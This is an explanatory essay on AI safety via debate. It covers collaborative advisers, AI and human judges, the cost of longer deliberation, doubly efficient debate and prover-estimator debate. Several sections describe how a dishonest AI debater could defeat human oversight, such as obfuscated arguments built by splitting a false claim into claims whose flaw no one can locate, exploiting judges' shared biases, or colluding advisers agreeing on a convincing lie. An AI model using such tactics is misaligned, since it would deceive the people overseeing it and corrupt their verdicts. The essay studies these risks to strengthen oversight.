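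The collaborative method beat debate by an average of 12.9 percentage points, but the gain varied widely between the two pairs of advisers. It was 21.3 points with GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking and 4.3 points with GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.

Debate did badly here. Since one of the two answers was always right, a judge could have scored 50% by flipping a coin. Debate therefore seems to have narrowed the choice to two answers without helping these judges pick the right one. They did better when they read each adviser's case separately, without any exchange.

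The collaborative method worked by taking most of the decision away from the judge. If the advisers agree on a wrong answer, which Jiang and colleagues call an agreement trap, the judge almost always accepts it. The judge's accuracy is therefore roughly:

chance that the advisers agree on the truth + chance that they still disagree × chance that the judge then picks correctly

The advisers agreed about 98% of the time, and the judge adopted their answer in 605 of 607 such cases. Replacing a judge who guessed with one who was always right would have raised accuracy by only about one percentage point. The judge's weaknesses therefore have little effect on the verdict, but the judge also provides almost no oversight. The method lost its advantage over debate with stronger judges, who did about three points better with debate.

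Following the better adviser in each pair would have been slightly more accurate on average, because that adviser had started with the right answer 64.6% of the time. Accuracy after the discussion was about 3 points higher than Kimi's own but about 8 points lower than Claude's.

Jiang and colleagues assume that the advisers are honest. Debate is zero-sum to avoid relying on that assumption, because two advisers rewarded for agreeing could learn to agree on a convincing lie. Jiang and colleagues' method is a promising way to use AI systems that developers already trust, but it does not provide a way to train trustworthy ones.

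### AI judges

If human judges are going to accept whatever capable AI systems agree on, an AI system could judge instead. The original proposal includes a model that learns from human verdicts and decides most of the training debates. Such a judge is fast and never gets tired, and because it learns from many verdicts, it can average out people's random errors. But it also learns their systematic errors, and may make them more often. For example, a debater using a misleading argument that fools 60% of people would win 60% of the time with human judges, but every time with an AI judge that always predicts the majority's verdict.

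Another kind of AI judge would be designed to be more accurate than people. It could start with better-informed priors and weigh evidence equally whether or not the conclusion is welcome, which would bring it closer to an ideal Bayesian reasoner. In experiments by Carro and colleagues and by Rahman and colleagues, AI judges were often more accurate than the human judges, though many of the AI judges already knew the relevant facts.

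AI judges also have biases. Khan and colleagues found that theirs favoured longer arguments and were influenced by the order in which the two sides appeared. They reduced the first bias with word limits and the second by having the AI judge each debate twice, with the order reversed. This would not work with people, because they would remember the debate the second time. Some AI biases are therefore easier to correct than human ones, provided that somebody knows about them.

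A harder problem is that many questions depend on what people value. A judge could follow Bayes' rule perfectly and still be wrong about what matters to someone, because the rule only governs how evidence should change beliefs. In the debate about Alaska and Bali, an AI judge might correctly estimate the chance that the passport arrives on time, but it would also need to know whether this traveller would risk a ruined holiday for warm weather. It could treat the traveller's preferences as an uncertain fact and learn about them, but the evidence would have to come from people, whose answers are subject to the biases the AI judge was supposed to avoid.

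In *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Michael argued that an AI model of the human overseer makes sense for standards of evidence, because people can reasonably agree on those. It works less well for values, since people want different things and the model may be used with people or in situations unlike those in its training. People may also ask for something other than what they want, and what they want now may differ from what they would want after reflection. Michael said that nobody knows how to resolve that last difference. AI judges therefore look more suitable for deciding whether a program works than whether a policy is fair.

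Even on factual questions, developers have to trust the judge. They are interested in debate because they cannot assume that a capable AI system will be honest, and they cannot assume it of a capable AI judge either. A judge with aims of its own could reward debaters for serving those aims. A judge closely related to the debaters may also miss the same things they do, and in Elasky and colleagues' study, the judge and the critic always came from the same model family. If developers had a system they could trust to recognise the truth on difficult questions, they might not need a debate.

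### Checking the judge instead of the debaters

An AI judge's job may be easier to do and to check than a debater's. The judge only has to choose between two answers after hearing the arguments, so a less capable model might be good enough, and developers may have more reason to trust such a model.

Elasky and colleagues provide some evidence that judging a solution is easier than producing one. Their stronger models solved 60–74% of the programming problems and logic puzzles, and correctly judged whether a proposed solution was right 76–91% of the time. This comparison exaggerates the difference, because a guess is much more likely to be right when judging a solution than when producing one. Accepting every solution would have given the correct judgment 55–78% of the time.

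A judge may also be easier to evaluate than a debater, because a verdict is simple to mark, whereas an argument can mislead in many ways. Askell suggested after the talk that researchers could test judges in advance on questions with verifiable answers. Developers could test an AI judge on far more debates than any person could read, and could train debaters to attack a copy of it before it decided anything important. Elasky and colleagues recommend checking, on the kind of question that developers plan to use, whether the critic is better than the judge at recognising correct answers and whether the judge verifies what the critic says.

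Such tests give AI judges an advantage over human judges, but the results may not hold during training. If a judge decides all 3,000 test debates correctly, its error rate on debates of that kind is probably below 0.1%. Training then gives the debaters a reason to produce debates of a different kind, and a fast AI judge allows them many more attempts to find its weaknesses than a person would.

Judging skill may not carry over from questions with known answers to questions that nobody can check. Irving and Askell saw this transfer as essential for trusting debate. On programming, Qwen3.5-35B scored 17 points higher after debate than with the solution alone, but on mathematics it scored only 5 points higher. If results differ this much between two technical subjects, success on both would be weak evidence of success on a subject as different as alignment research.

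Questions about values have no answer key apart from people's own considered judgments. To test an AI judge on these questions, developers would first need to find out what people conclude when they have enough time and help to think them through.

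## Giving human judges more time

The second response to judges' errors is to give judges more time. Most of the experiments so far asked people for quick verdicts. For *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, the researchers planned 15 minutes for the whole session, including questionnaires, and their software let people click through the shortest debate in about a minute. People may decide differently after an afternoon's thought, with practice and good instructions.

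### The answer a person would reach in the end

In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell describe the ideal that giving judges more time aims at. A person's answer at reflective equilibrium is the one they would give if they had all the knowledge in the world, could think for as long as they liked, and had their biases pointed out in a way that helped them avoid those biases. One could define an aligned AI system as one that acts on such answers.

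More time gives judges only part of what they need. One of Irving and Askell's examples is whether an injury amounts to medical malpractice, which may take detailed knowledge of both medicine and law. In five hours, a judge can follow a careful explanation of the case but can't gain a surgeon's expertise. The debaters are supposed to supply the missing knowledge and point out biases, so extra time is most useful to a judge who also has good debaters.

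Irving and Askell doubt that reflective equilibrium is well defined for real people. They cite Sugden's remark that a human being is not a perfectly rational agent trapped inside "an error-prone psychological shell". If Sugden is right, removing a person's errors may not reveal a fixed set of values. Someone might settle firmly on one view of assisted dying after hearing the arguments in one order, and on the opposite view after hearing them in another. A debater who influenced the order could then influence the outcome, even if the judge had unlimited time. Irving and Askell also expect that people and cultures would still disagree at reflective equilibrium.

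They still think debate might work without a precise ideal, because a conversation can persuade someone for good reasons even if that person relies partly on intuition and emotion. Factual questions are easier because their answers don't depend on how the judge deliberates, so experimenters can test whether more time brings people closer to the truth.

### What extra time corrects

Belief bias leads people to accept invalid arguments whose conclusions they believe, such as "all flowers need water, roses need water, so roses are flowers." The conclusion is true but doesn't follow, since the same reasoning would prove that cats are flowers. A common theory is that people quickly form an answer based on their beliefs, and slower reasoning can then correct it. If so, hurrying people should make the bias worse.

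Irving and colleagues noted conflicting evidence on this when they proposed debate. Evans and Curtis-Holmes (2005) gave people ten seconds to evaluate arguments like the one about roses, and belief bias increased. *Reasoning under time pressure* (2009) describes two experiments with a different kind of argument, in which people draw conclusions from "if … then" statements. Time pressure made them draw far fewer conclusions but didn't affect their belief bias. The bias was also just as strong when the researchers told participants to assume the statements were true. A debate is likely to contain both kinds of argument, so extra time might help judges with only part of it.

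Stupple, Ball and colleagues (2011), in *When logic and belief collide*, found that the people with the strongest belief bias also answered quickly. This doesn't show that slowing them down would help, because careful people may simply take longer. Trippas, Thompson and Handley (2016), in *When fast logic meets slow belief*, dispute the theory that belief is fast and logic is slow. They argue that people process the two in parallel, so logic can be fast and belief slow. On their account, a longer pause also gives a judge's beliefs more time to affect the verdict.

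Experiments on news headlines are closer to debate, because they concern claims about the world that people may want to believe. Some psychologists think deliberation helps people reject false headlines. Others think people use it to defend their political identity, so more thinking entrenches their views. Supporters of the second view point out that people who are good with numbers are more polarised about climate change and gun control.

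*Fake news, fast and slow* (Bago, Rand and Pennycook, 2020) tested the two views by varying how much people could deliberate. In its main experiment, 1,012 participants each judged 16 headlines that had appeared on social media. Half the headlines were false, and the true and false headlines were each split evenly between ones that favoured Democrats and ones that favoured Republicans. Most participants answered twice, first within seven seconds while memorising a pattern of dots, and then again with no time limit or other task. The rest answered once, with no time limit.

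Rethinking reduced the odds of accepting a false headline by about a third. Someone who had accepted 30% of false headlines would then accept about 23%. Belief in true headlines hardly changed. People were more willing to accept headlines that suited their party, and rethinking left this partisan gap about the same.

Sultan, Tump and colleagues (2022), in *Time pressure reduces misinformation discrimination ability but does not alter response bias*, found something similar with 760 people, half of whom had six seconds per headline while the others had no limit. Accuracy was 69.6% with the limit and 72.7% without it. The ability to tell true headlines from false ones, on a measure similar to d′, was 1.17 with the limit and 1.44 without it. Both groups leaned towards calling headlines false, and party loyalty affected the answers of both. In a later smartphone study, *AI-supported real-time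 news evaluation reveals effects of time constraint on misinformation discernment*, participants rated current headlines throughout the day. A seven-second limit again increased belief in false news but not in true news.

These results are only moderately encouraging for debate. More time made people more accurate, but it left the partisan bias in place, and a debater can learn to use a bias that always points the same way. *Probabilistic causal reasoning under time pressure* (Kolvoort, Fisher and colleagues, 2024) similarly found that time pressure did not account for all the errors people made when reasoning from causes to effects. This suggests that the errors have several causes and that more time would not remove them all.

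The experiments also compare giving people a few seconds with giving them slightly longer. In a pilot with no time limit, participants in Sultan and colleagues' study took a median of 6.9 seconds per headline. Nobody in these studies spent hours on a question or heard two capable opponents argue about it, so the gain from giving judges five hours instead of 15 minutes could be much larger than the effects measured here, or close to zero.

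In Bago and colleagues' experiment, people who first gave a hurried answer were less accurate in their final answers than people who answered only once, without time pressure, when the headlines did not suit their party. The hurried answer seems to have made their later judgment worse. A judge with five hours might therefore do better without being asked for a provisional verdict at the start, which many debate experiments require.

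### Choosing and instructing judges

Irving and colleagues listed several remedies in case people turn out to be poor judges. Most are ways to get better individual judges: choose them more carefully, give them better instructions, or train them. The other is to combine several people's votes, which Carro and colleagues later tried.

Some evidence suggests that developers could select less biased judges. Irving and colleagues cite Stanovich and West (1997), who could partly predict a person's belief bias from tests of cognitive ability and open-mindedness, and Torrens (1999), who found less bias among people who were good at imagining alternative versions of an argument's premises. But a test that works in one situation may not work in another. *The influence of cognitive ability and instructional set on causal conditional inference* (Evans, Handley and colleagues) found that more intelligent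 participants were less influenced by their beliefs when told to reason strictly by logic, but not when the instructions asked for everyday reasoning. Selecting intelligent judges therefore might not help if they are asked only for their opinion.

Developers could also select judges by comparing their verdicts with those of other judges, experts, or people who had more time, as Irving and Askell suggest. Agreement with other judges is the easiest of these to measure but the most dangerous to select for, because if most people share a mistake, the test would remove the few who don't make it. Comparing judges with people who had more time avoids this problem only if those people have overcome the mistake.

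Instructions have had mixed effects. Irving and colleagues cite Kahan's (2014) finding that people can score higher on science tests when told to answer from what they know instead of what they believe. They also report a surprising result by Goel and Vartanian (2011), in which strong negative emotions reduced belief bias. A very small brain-imaging study, *Dissociable Neural Systems Underwrite Logical Reasoning in the Context of Induced Emotions*, found weak evidence for the opposite effect. Its participants tended to do worse on arguments that conflicted with their beliefs after seeing emotional pictures, whether pleasant or unpleasant. It is too early to say whether debaters should try to influence judges' emotions.

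The paper on the detective-story experiment proposes a checklist on which the judge would assess the evidence on each side, the logic, and the replies to objections before choosing a winner. It notes that similar aids for court judges have made different judges' decisions more alike. This helps if the differences came from random error, but judges who share a bias can agree more closely and still be wrong.

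### Superforecasters and superjudges

The most hopeful precedent for training judges comes from forecasting. Philip Tetlock's Good Judgment Project asked volunteers to predict world events and found that some amateurs were much better at it than their peers and many professionals. Irving and Askell write that these "superforecasters" stayed accurate for years, even with limited time and information, and seemed less prone to cognitive biases. Their success came from methods that other people could partly learn. Brief training in probability improved ordinary forecasters for a year or two, and superforecasters did even better when they worked in teams. Irving and Askell hope that researchers could similarly find or train "superjudges" for debate.

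Forecasters eventually learn what happened, so they can see their mistakes and the organisers can see whom to trust. Debate is meant for questions whose answers the judges may never learn. Researchers can train judges on questions with known answers, and Michael and colleagues recommend including hard questions that exploit common biases or on which judges have strong but mistaken beliefs. The judges' skill would have to carry over to questions without known answers. Irving and Askell think it might, because skill at evaluating arguments could transfer between subjects even where expertise does not.

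Forecasters also have no opponent who studies them, since the events they predict, such as elections, don't depend on what they tend to overlook. A debater trained on a judge's verdicts can learn what the judge tends to overlook, so a superjudge would have to be good at resisting arguments designed to exploit those oversights.

Long professional experience does not by itself make someone's judgments reliable. *Man and machine* (2026) reports an estimate by Rambachan that at least 20% of court judges make systematic mistakes when predicting whether defendants will commit misconduct. Judges get poor feedback on these predictions, because a judge who detains someone never learns how that person would have behaved if released. People supervising a very capable AI system could get similarly poor feedback.

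### The price of five hours

A developer who needs verdicts on 10,000 debates could roughly estimate the cost from the detective-story experiment, which paid its participants the equivalent of $18 an hour.

| Debates | Time per verdict | Person-hours | Cost at $18 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 15 minutes | 2,500 | $45,000 |
| 10,000 | 5 hours | 50,000 | $900,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 15 minutes | 250,000 | $4.5 million |
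| 1,000,000 | 5 hours | 5,000,000 | $90 million |

If each verdict takes five hours, judging 10,000 debates would take 28 people a year, at 1,800 working hours each, and judging a million would take almost 2,800 people. Irving and Askell could not rule out that alignment would take millions or tens of millions of short interactions with people. Skilled judges would also cost far more than $18 an hour. A large AI company could probably afford them, but finding and training thousands of good judges would be harder.

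The same budget can pay for one five-hour verdict or 20 verdicts of 15 minutes each. Suppose each quick judge is right 60% of the time and their mistakes are independent. A majority of 20 would be right about 81% of the time, with ties settled by a coin toss, so a slow judge would have to be right more often than that to be worth the money. But if a shared bias makes each quick judge right only 40% of the time on some question, the majority would be right only about 19% of the time. A slow judge who overcame the bias would then be far more valuable than any number of quick ones. Long deliberation is therefore worth paying for mostly when it corrects systematic errors, and the main experiments give little evidence that a bit more time does so.

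Developers could save money by giving each debate only the time it needs. UK AISI lists as an open question whether giving people more time to reflect helps alignment overall, given that more time per judgment means less training data. It also asks whether people can learn how long to spend on a choice. In theory, the best policy is to decide both very easy and very hard questions quickly, because extra thought changes little in either case. But judges would have to recognise early that a question was too hard to resolve, and a losing debater would have a reason to make it look that way.

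### Predicting verdicts instead of collecting them

To reduce the human time that debate requires, Irving and colleagues proposed training a model on human verdicts and letting it decide most of the debates. Developers can check the model's verdict against a person's on the same debate. Irving and colleagues expected the model to need less data than the debaters because they assumed that judging a debate is easier than taking part in one.

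Using a model to predict human verdicts could make long deliberation practical. If people spent five hours on each of 10,000 debates, and a model predicted the verdicts they would reach with the same time on the other 990,000, the human work would total 50,000 hours. People would need five times as long to judge all million debates at 15 minutes each.

A model that predicts only the more likely winner can exaggerate the errors that judges share. Michael and colleagues suggest training it instead on the probabilities that judges assign. A misleading argument that leaves judges 60% confident on average would then score about 0.6 each time, rather than always winning. The model would no longer exaggerate the judges' error, but it would still reproduce it, so the misleading debater would outscore the honest one, who would receive about 0.4.

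A simple model can closely copy an individual court judge's rulings. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) fitted small decision trees, which are short sequences of yes-or-no questions, to the rulings of 21 judges, using facts such as a defendant's age, pending cases and earlier revocations. For most judges, the trees reproduced between 75% and 100% of the decisions. But a tree fitted to one judge was much worse at predicting another's rulings. One pair of judges disagreed in 94% of cases involving people aged 24 or younger.

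A model that predicts a judge's verdicts can therefore be very accurate while copying that judge's peculiar treatment of young people, because its accuracy measures how often it agrees with the judge. A biased judge who follows a simple rule is especially easy to predict.

The model also makes its own errors on debates unlike those it learned from. Michael and colleagues recommend continuing to collect human judgments on new subjects, and as the debaters improve, to keep the model up to date. Each new round of five-hour verdicts is expensive and slow, and the debaters may change while people are still deliberating. A developer might instead have a model simulate longer deliberation than any person has carried out, but its verdicts would be harder to check because there are no human verdicts to compare them with.

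### Signs that more time is not helping

Irving and colleagues describe a warning sign that researchers can detect without knowing the correct answer, which is that new arguments are still changing the judge's mind at the end of the debate. If each new statement swings the judge to the other side, the verdict depends mostly on when the debate stopped. Longer deliberation should make these swings smaller. If a judge favours Alice after one hour, Bob after two and Alice again after five, the extra time has not produced a stable verdict.

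Experimenters can track how a judge's opinion changes by asking for it at several points, as Irving and colleagues suggest. But Bago and colleagues' result suggests that giving an early answer may make a judge less willing to change it, so the opinion could look more settled than it is. It would be safer to ask each judge only once, with separate groups answering after one, two and five hours.

Judges can settle on a wrong verdict, so experimenters also need to compare judges' confidence with their accuracy on questions whose answers the experimenters know. If judges' confidence rises from 70% after 15 minutes to 90% after five hours, they should be right about 90% of the time after five hours. If they are still right only 70% of the time, the extra time has increased their confidence but not their accuracy.

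In Recchia and colleagues' study, 20 minutes of research made people more confident in GPT-4's wrong answers. Rahman and colleagues found that among judges with mainstream beliefs who were wrong both before and after a session, confidence rose by 20.0% with consultancy and 9.9% with debate. Having an opponent seems to limit false confidence but not prevent it.

A judge's confidence is therefore a poor guide to when they should stop, even though it correlated with accuracy in the study by Carro and colleagues. If giving judges more time fails these tests for some kind of question, Irving and Askell recommend giving up on those questions and training AI systems not to pretend they can answer them. They consider this safe in most cases, because people can usually delay a decision that might be catastrophic.

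## Checking a long deliberation through a few human judgments

Giving each judge five hours per debate is expensive, and even that may be far too little for the hardest questions. In a stronger version of the same response, the debaters argue about what a person would conclude after thinking for weeks or years. One debater writes down how this hypothetical deliberation would go, the other looks for a mistake, and a person checks only the disputed step.

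### Doubly efficient debate

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024) formalizes this idea mathematically by treating a long deliberation as a computation that follows instructions in ordinary language. When an instruction requires human judgement, the computation makes a human query, which means it puts one small question to a person and takes the answer as given.

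In one example, a researcher wants to know whether caffeine helps college students learn. The researcher plans to find the existing studies, discard any with clear methodological flaws, keep only randomised trials that measured final exam performance after at least six weeks, and analyse the results. Software can do the statistics, but deciding whether a study has a clear flaw takes judgement. Assessing 600 studies at ten minutes each would take a person 100 hours.

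The debate reduces this to one assessment:

1. Alice writes out the whole computation, including the answer she predicts a person would give to every human query. This is the transcript.
2. Bob, who can also predict human answers, names one step that he says is wrong and the earlier steps it depends on.
3. The judge checks that step alone. If it contains a human query, a person answers it.
4. Alice wins if the step is correct, and Bob wins if it is not.

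Suppose there are only six studies and the question is whether at least four are sound. Only three are, but Alice says four are.

| Study | Alice's prediction of the human verdict | Alice's running total | Actual human verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sound | 1 | Sound |
| 2 | Flawed | 1 | Flawed |
| 3 | Sound | 2 | Sound |
| 4 | Sound | 3 | Flawed |
| 5 | Flawed | 3 | Flawed |
| 6 | Sound | 4 | Sound |

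Bob names the fourth line, the judge reads the fourth study and finds it flawed, and Alice loses. She could instead have reported all six verdicts truthfully and added an extra one to the total on some line, but then Bob would have named that line and the judge would have needed to check only the addition. With 600 studies, the judge would still check one line.

The proof follows the same reasoning. If Alice's answer is right, she can write the true transcript, and any step Bob names will pass. If her answer is wrong, at least one step must be wrong, because a computation with no wrong steps ends in the right answer. Bob can do the computation himself and find the step where her transcript differs from his.

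For a computation of T steps, the honest debater has a winning strategy under the theorem that takes time roughly proportional to T log T, only slightly longer than solving the problem takes. The strategy works even if the dishonest debater has unlimited computing power, and the number of human queries stays constant however large T is. "Doubly efficient" means that the honest debater and the judge both have a manageable amount of work, whereas the PSPACE result put no limit on the honest debater's work.

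People answer the disputed queries during training, so the debaters learn from real judgements as well as their own predictions. After training, no people take part. The developer accepts Alice's answer unless Bob points out a flaw. Alice can also devise the plan herself, but the transcript must then include her justification for it, and Bob can dispute any step of that too.

This is much less demanding than weighing a whole debate, because the judge only has to answer one small question the way they would have answered it during the long deliberation. However, the method reproduces any flaws in that deliberation. If a person would have dismissed every study with an unwelcome result, the honest transcript will contain those dismissals. Someone also has to choose the instructions the imagined person follows, and the theorem does not show which instructions lead to good conclusions. So although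 the method makes one particular deliberation easy to check, it does not solve the problem of defining reflective equilibrium.

### When people would answer differently

People may disagree about whether a study has a clear flaw. To allow for this, Brown-Cohen and colleagues also treat a human answer as random, as if the procedure asked a randomly chosen person. Alice then has to predict a probability, for instance a three-quarters chance that the person would see a clear flaw in the study. If Bob disputes her prediction, the judge asks many people, and Alice wins if the share who see a clear flaw is close enough to three quarters.

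The transcript still needs a definite answer at each step to continue. Alice and Bob therefore each supply a random number without seeing the other's, and the two numbers together select yes or no with the probability Alice stated. As long as one of them chooses at random, the other cannot steer the outcome.

Small errors in the probabilities could add up over a long computation, so the theorem needs a stability condition. A computation is K-Lipschitz if replacing the human answers with slightly different ones always satisfies:

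change in the probability of the final answer < K × largest change in the probability of any human answer

The number of human queries is then proportional to K², and the honest side wins at least three times in five. Repeating the debate and taking the majority result makes the honest side more likely to win.

To see what the condition rules out, suppose 1,000 people answer a yes-or-no question and each answer has a 0.1% chance of being recorded wrongly. The mistakes will hardly change the share of yes answers. But if the conclusion depends on whether the number of yes answers is odd or even, each mistake reverses it, and it will be wrong about 43% of the time. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider a conclusion that fragile almost meaningless, even if someone could ask everyone.

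Any computation meets the condition if K is about as large as the number of steps, but then the debate saves nothing. For the debate to save work on a computation of a million steps, K has to be well below 1,000. Even a constant number of queries can be large. When K is 1, the formula in the written proof requires the judge to collect about 20 million answers to the disputed question in order to detect errors of a sixth of a percentage point. Researchers rarely try to keep such numbers small in proofs like this, and the computer-checked version uses different ones. A practical version could use much less precision, but the theorem would not cover it.

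### How little the judge has to read

*Debate is efficient with your time* measures the judge's work by debate query complexity, the smallest number of bits that a judge must read to decide a debate correctly. It models a computation as a network of logic gates, each of which combines two bits into one. Alice writes down the output of every gate, and Bob names one that he says is wrong. The judge reads Bob's message, Alice's value for that gate and the values of its two inputs. For a network of s gates, this comes to:

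bits read ≤ log₂(s) + 3

The judge needs to read about 23 bits for a circuit with a million gates and about 43 for one with a trillion. No other set of rules could do much better, because if the answer depends on every bit of a million-bit input, the judge must read at least 20 bits. Letting the judge choose at random which bits to read could lower that minimum by only about three.

The figure of 23 bits may understate the difficulty of the judge's task. Twenty of those bits only identify which gate to check. The judge must still check it, and if the gate stands for a human judgement, that could take a minute or a week. The paper leaves open how such judgements would affect the count. It also assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power, so Bob can always find the faulty gate.

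### The boss and the perpetual-motion machine

These theorems also assume that a person can answer the disputed question once the debaters have isolated it. In an online exchange about doubly efficient debate, a critic gave an example where this seems doubtful. An inventor has a large box that supposedly produces electricity forever. You have to debate the inventor in front of your boss, who thinks the box works. You say perpetual-motion machines are impossible, but your boss doesn't know the idea or the reasoning behind it. The inventor plugs something in, the box powers it, and your boss is convinced.

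A defender of debate replied that you can break your claim into parts. Energy cannot be created or destroyed, electricity is a form of energy, and the box has no infinite source of energy, so it cannot produce electricity forever. The inventor must dispute one of these statements, and the debate then continues on that statement alone. If it is the first, you can break it down again, into claims about how often physicists have tested it and what they found. Eventually you reach a prediction about a particular experiment, which the boss can carry out. The boss can then give the right verdict without understanding why perpetual motion is impossible.

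The critic thought that no practical number of experiments could establish such a general law for someone who lacked concepts like potential energy and entropy. Without those concepts, the boss would have to consider every kind of machine separately, and the inventor could point to the sun as one that has never stopped. The boss might also ask what energy is and not understand the answer.

The defender expected that enough time and explanation could close the gap between debaters and judges, and wanted to develop AI systems in steps that would keep the gap small. The critic replied that some gaps between people are already too large to close this way.

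Even if the defender is right that the boss could eventually learn the concepts, doubly efficient debate may require the boss to judge a step without having learned them. Suppose the boss could settle the question after three years of studying physics. Alice could write a transcript of those three years, but its later steps would rely on concepts from the earlier ones. If Bob disputes a step from the third year, the boss has to check it without having done the studying. The mathematical model avoids this by assuming that each step depends on only a few short pieces of the transcript. Developers could ask a physicist to check the step instead, but only as long as some human expert has the necessary concepts.

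The debaters are usually copies of the same AI system, so the defender expected you to know how the inventor's trick worked and be able to show the boss. But the defender conceded that debate would fail if you and the inventor both knew from theory that the box could not work, but neither knew where the mistake in the inventor's argument was.

### Flaws that neither debater can find

Other researchers had already seen this happen in debates between people. In 2020, Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* reported experiments in which people who knew physics debated physics problems before judges who knew little physics. The judges were online workers who had answered five critical-reasoning questions correctly and at least one easy physics question incorrectly.

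The researchers kept changing the rules to stop dishonest debaters from winning. When debaters were evasive, the researchers made them state explicit claims and continued each round with just one disputed claim. When a debater used an ambiguous phrase and later chose whichever meaning suited them, the researchers let the opponent question the debater's teammate, who had seen only the earlier part of the debate.

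The researchers found no rule that stopped obfuscated arguments, whose flaws neither debater can locate. As far as they could tell, a dishonest debater could construct one for every physics question they studied, including ones about an iceberg, a circular train track and a ball on a string. At each early branch of these arguments, it was unclear which half contained the mistake. Honest arguments did not look very different. In two that the researchers partly wrote out, less than half of the argument already contained about 30 claims.

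The method for constructing such an argument is simple. To defend a false claim F, Alice picks another claim A that is about as likely to be true as false, and argues:

- A is true.
- If A is true, then F is true.

Exactly one of these statements is false. If A is true, the second statement is false, because F is false. If A is false, the first statement is false. But nobody can tell which one is false without knowing whether A is true. Alice can defend each statement in the same way with new claims, which gives four statements, exactly one of them false. After ten rounds of splitting, there are 1,024 statements, and one picked at random is almost certainly true.

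The prime-counting game had the same weakness, because Bob had to know which half of a range contained the false count. He could work this out for the numbers below 16, but for the numbers below 2¹⁰⁰ he might know that Alice's total was wrong and still have no practical way to tell which half to dispute.

### Why a better judge does not help

In a hypothetical example, two arguments each contain 1,024 claims, and an argument is sound only if all its claims are true. One argument is honest and has no false claims, while the other is obfuscated and has one. In both cases Alice says the argument is sound, and Bob says it contains a mistake he cannot find. The judge starts with even odds that Alice is honest. Each claim concerns a fact that someone has to observe, so the judge cannot settle it by thinking.

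If the judge checks m randomly chosen claims and all are true, this would have been certain with the honest argument and would have had a probability of 1 − m/1,024 with the obfuscated one. Bayes' rule then gives:

| Claims checked, all true | Probability that Alice is honest |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 10 | 50.2% |
| 100 | 52.6% |
| 512 | 66.7% |
| 971 | 95% |

These are the verdicts of an ideal Bayesian reasoner. Even this judge has to check almost the whole argument, because better reasoning cannot supply the missing evidence. If the claims were purely mathematical, a judge with unlimited computing power could find the flaw alone, but would then not need a debate.

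An ideal judge treats a debater's silence as evidence, so it helps if the honest debater can explain how strong that evidence is. For this reason, Barnes and Christiano doubt that the tactic would work in some mathematical cases. For example, a quick test can show that a very large number has factors without finding them. Alice could claim that the number has no factors below a certain size and none above it, and Bob would know that one of these claims was false but not which. But he could explain to the judge that it is easy to test whether such a number has factors and hard to find them, so his failure to find one is very weak evidence for Alice's claims.

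In the physics debates, the honest side might distrust an argument because of an intuition built up from many similar problems. The judge lacks that experience and cannot tell whether the intuition is sound. In an interview with Filan on the AI safety podcast AXRP, Barnes described a broader kind of knowledge that debate is bad at extracting. An AI system may rely on a rule of thumb because it worked throughout its training data, and nobody can check that claim in a debate without going through the data again.

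Barnes and Christiano concluded that we can trust an argument only if it is short enough to search for flaws or if its conclusion would survive a few of them. They believed that many important decisions could not be justified by either kind of argument. Their examples come from people debating a few physics problems, so the examples don't show how often trained AI debaters would make arguments too long to search for a flaw. Irving wrote in 2025 that most later experiments had been too small to detect this tactic.

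Doubly efficient debate avoids the problem because Alice has to write out every step and Bob can check them all. But this means the debaters have to go through the whole argument. If each claim rests on ten others and this continues for six levels, the full argument ends in a million basic claims. In a debate that follows one path, Alice would state only 60 claims, ten at each level. Researchers had hoped that debate would let AI systems settle arguments too large for anyone, including the systems themselves, to write out in full.

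### Estimating instead of finding the flaw

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) tried to keep the efficiency of following one path without requiring Bob to find the flaw, in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*. Alice, the prover, breaks her answer into a few subclaims. Bob, the estimator, gives a probability that each is true. Alice chooses one subclaim to pursue, says whether Bob's probability for it is too high, too low or about right, and breaks that subclaim down in turn. They repeat this until the remaining claim is simple enough for a person to judge.

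Once Alice has broken down the chosen subclaim, Bob estimates the new parts, and those estimates imply a new probability for the subclaim itself. If the new probability differs from Bob's earlier one, he has been inconsistent. Alice is rewarded if she predicted the direction of the change and penalised if she predicted the opposite:

Alice's average reward = weight × direction × (new probability − old probability)

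The direction is +1 if Alice said the old probability was too low, −1 if she said it was too high and 0 if she said it was about right. Suppose Bob first gives a claim a probability of 90%, but his estimates for its parts imply 60%. Alice gains 0.3 times that round's weight if she said "too high" and loses the same amount if she said "too low". In the last round, the person's answer replaces the new probability, counting as 1 for yes and 0 for no. Alice also receives a small reward at the start if her answer agrees with Bob's initial estimate. Bob's reward is always the negative of Alice's.

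Now suppose that Alice presents an obfuscated argument with ten parts, of which exactly one is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob gives each part a 90% chance of being true. He also says that they cannot all be true, which he can do because he estimates the probability of each combination of answers. If Alice picks a part and says "too low", she gains 0.1 in the nine cases out of ten where the part is true and loses 0.9 in the other:

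(0.9 × 0.1) − (0.1 × 0.9) = 0

If she says "too high", the signs reverse and the average is still zero. Bob has kept her from gaining anything, even though he hasn't found the false part.

The procedure therefore needs Bob to reason well about probabilities, while the human judge only answers one simple question at the end. Even Bob doesn't have to be an ideal Bayesian reasoner, as long as Alice cannot predict the errors in his estimates.

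### What the guarantee requires

If Alice is honest, knows the answers to her subclaims and makes a stable argument, she is guaranteed a minimum average reward, whatever Bob does. If she often gives wrong answers, Bob has a strategy that keeps her average reward below that minimum. Training should therefore favour the honest strategy, provided that training reaches a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which Alice commits to a strategy and Bob then chooses his best reply.

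An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim has at most probability ε of being reversed, the main claim has at most probability ρ × ε of being reversed. A smaller ρ means a more stable argument.

Suppose the main claim is that most studies of a drug found it effective, and two thirds of them did. A sixth of all the studies, or a quarter of the favourable ones, would have to change sides to overturn the majority. If that quarter is chosen at random, each favourable study has a one in four chance of changing, but the majority is certain to be overturned, so ρ is 4. If the main claim instead requires ten subclaims to all be true, a single error is enough to make it fail. If that error is equally likely to be in any of the ten, each subclaim has only a one in ten chance of being false, but the main claim is certain to fail, so ρ is 10. For the argument with 1,024 claims, ρ would be 1,024.

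The guarantee holds on average over many questions, and its conditions are demanding. With ρ equal to 4 and five levels of subclaims, Alice will be right on more than 95% of questions if, on all but about one question in 410,000, her arguments are stable and she knows the answers to all her subclaims. The actual requirement may be weaker, since the proof allows for the worst case.

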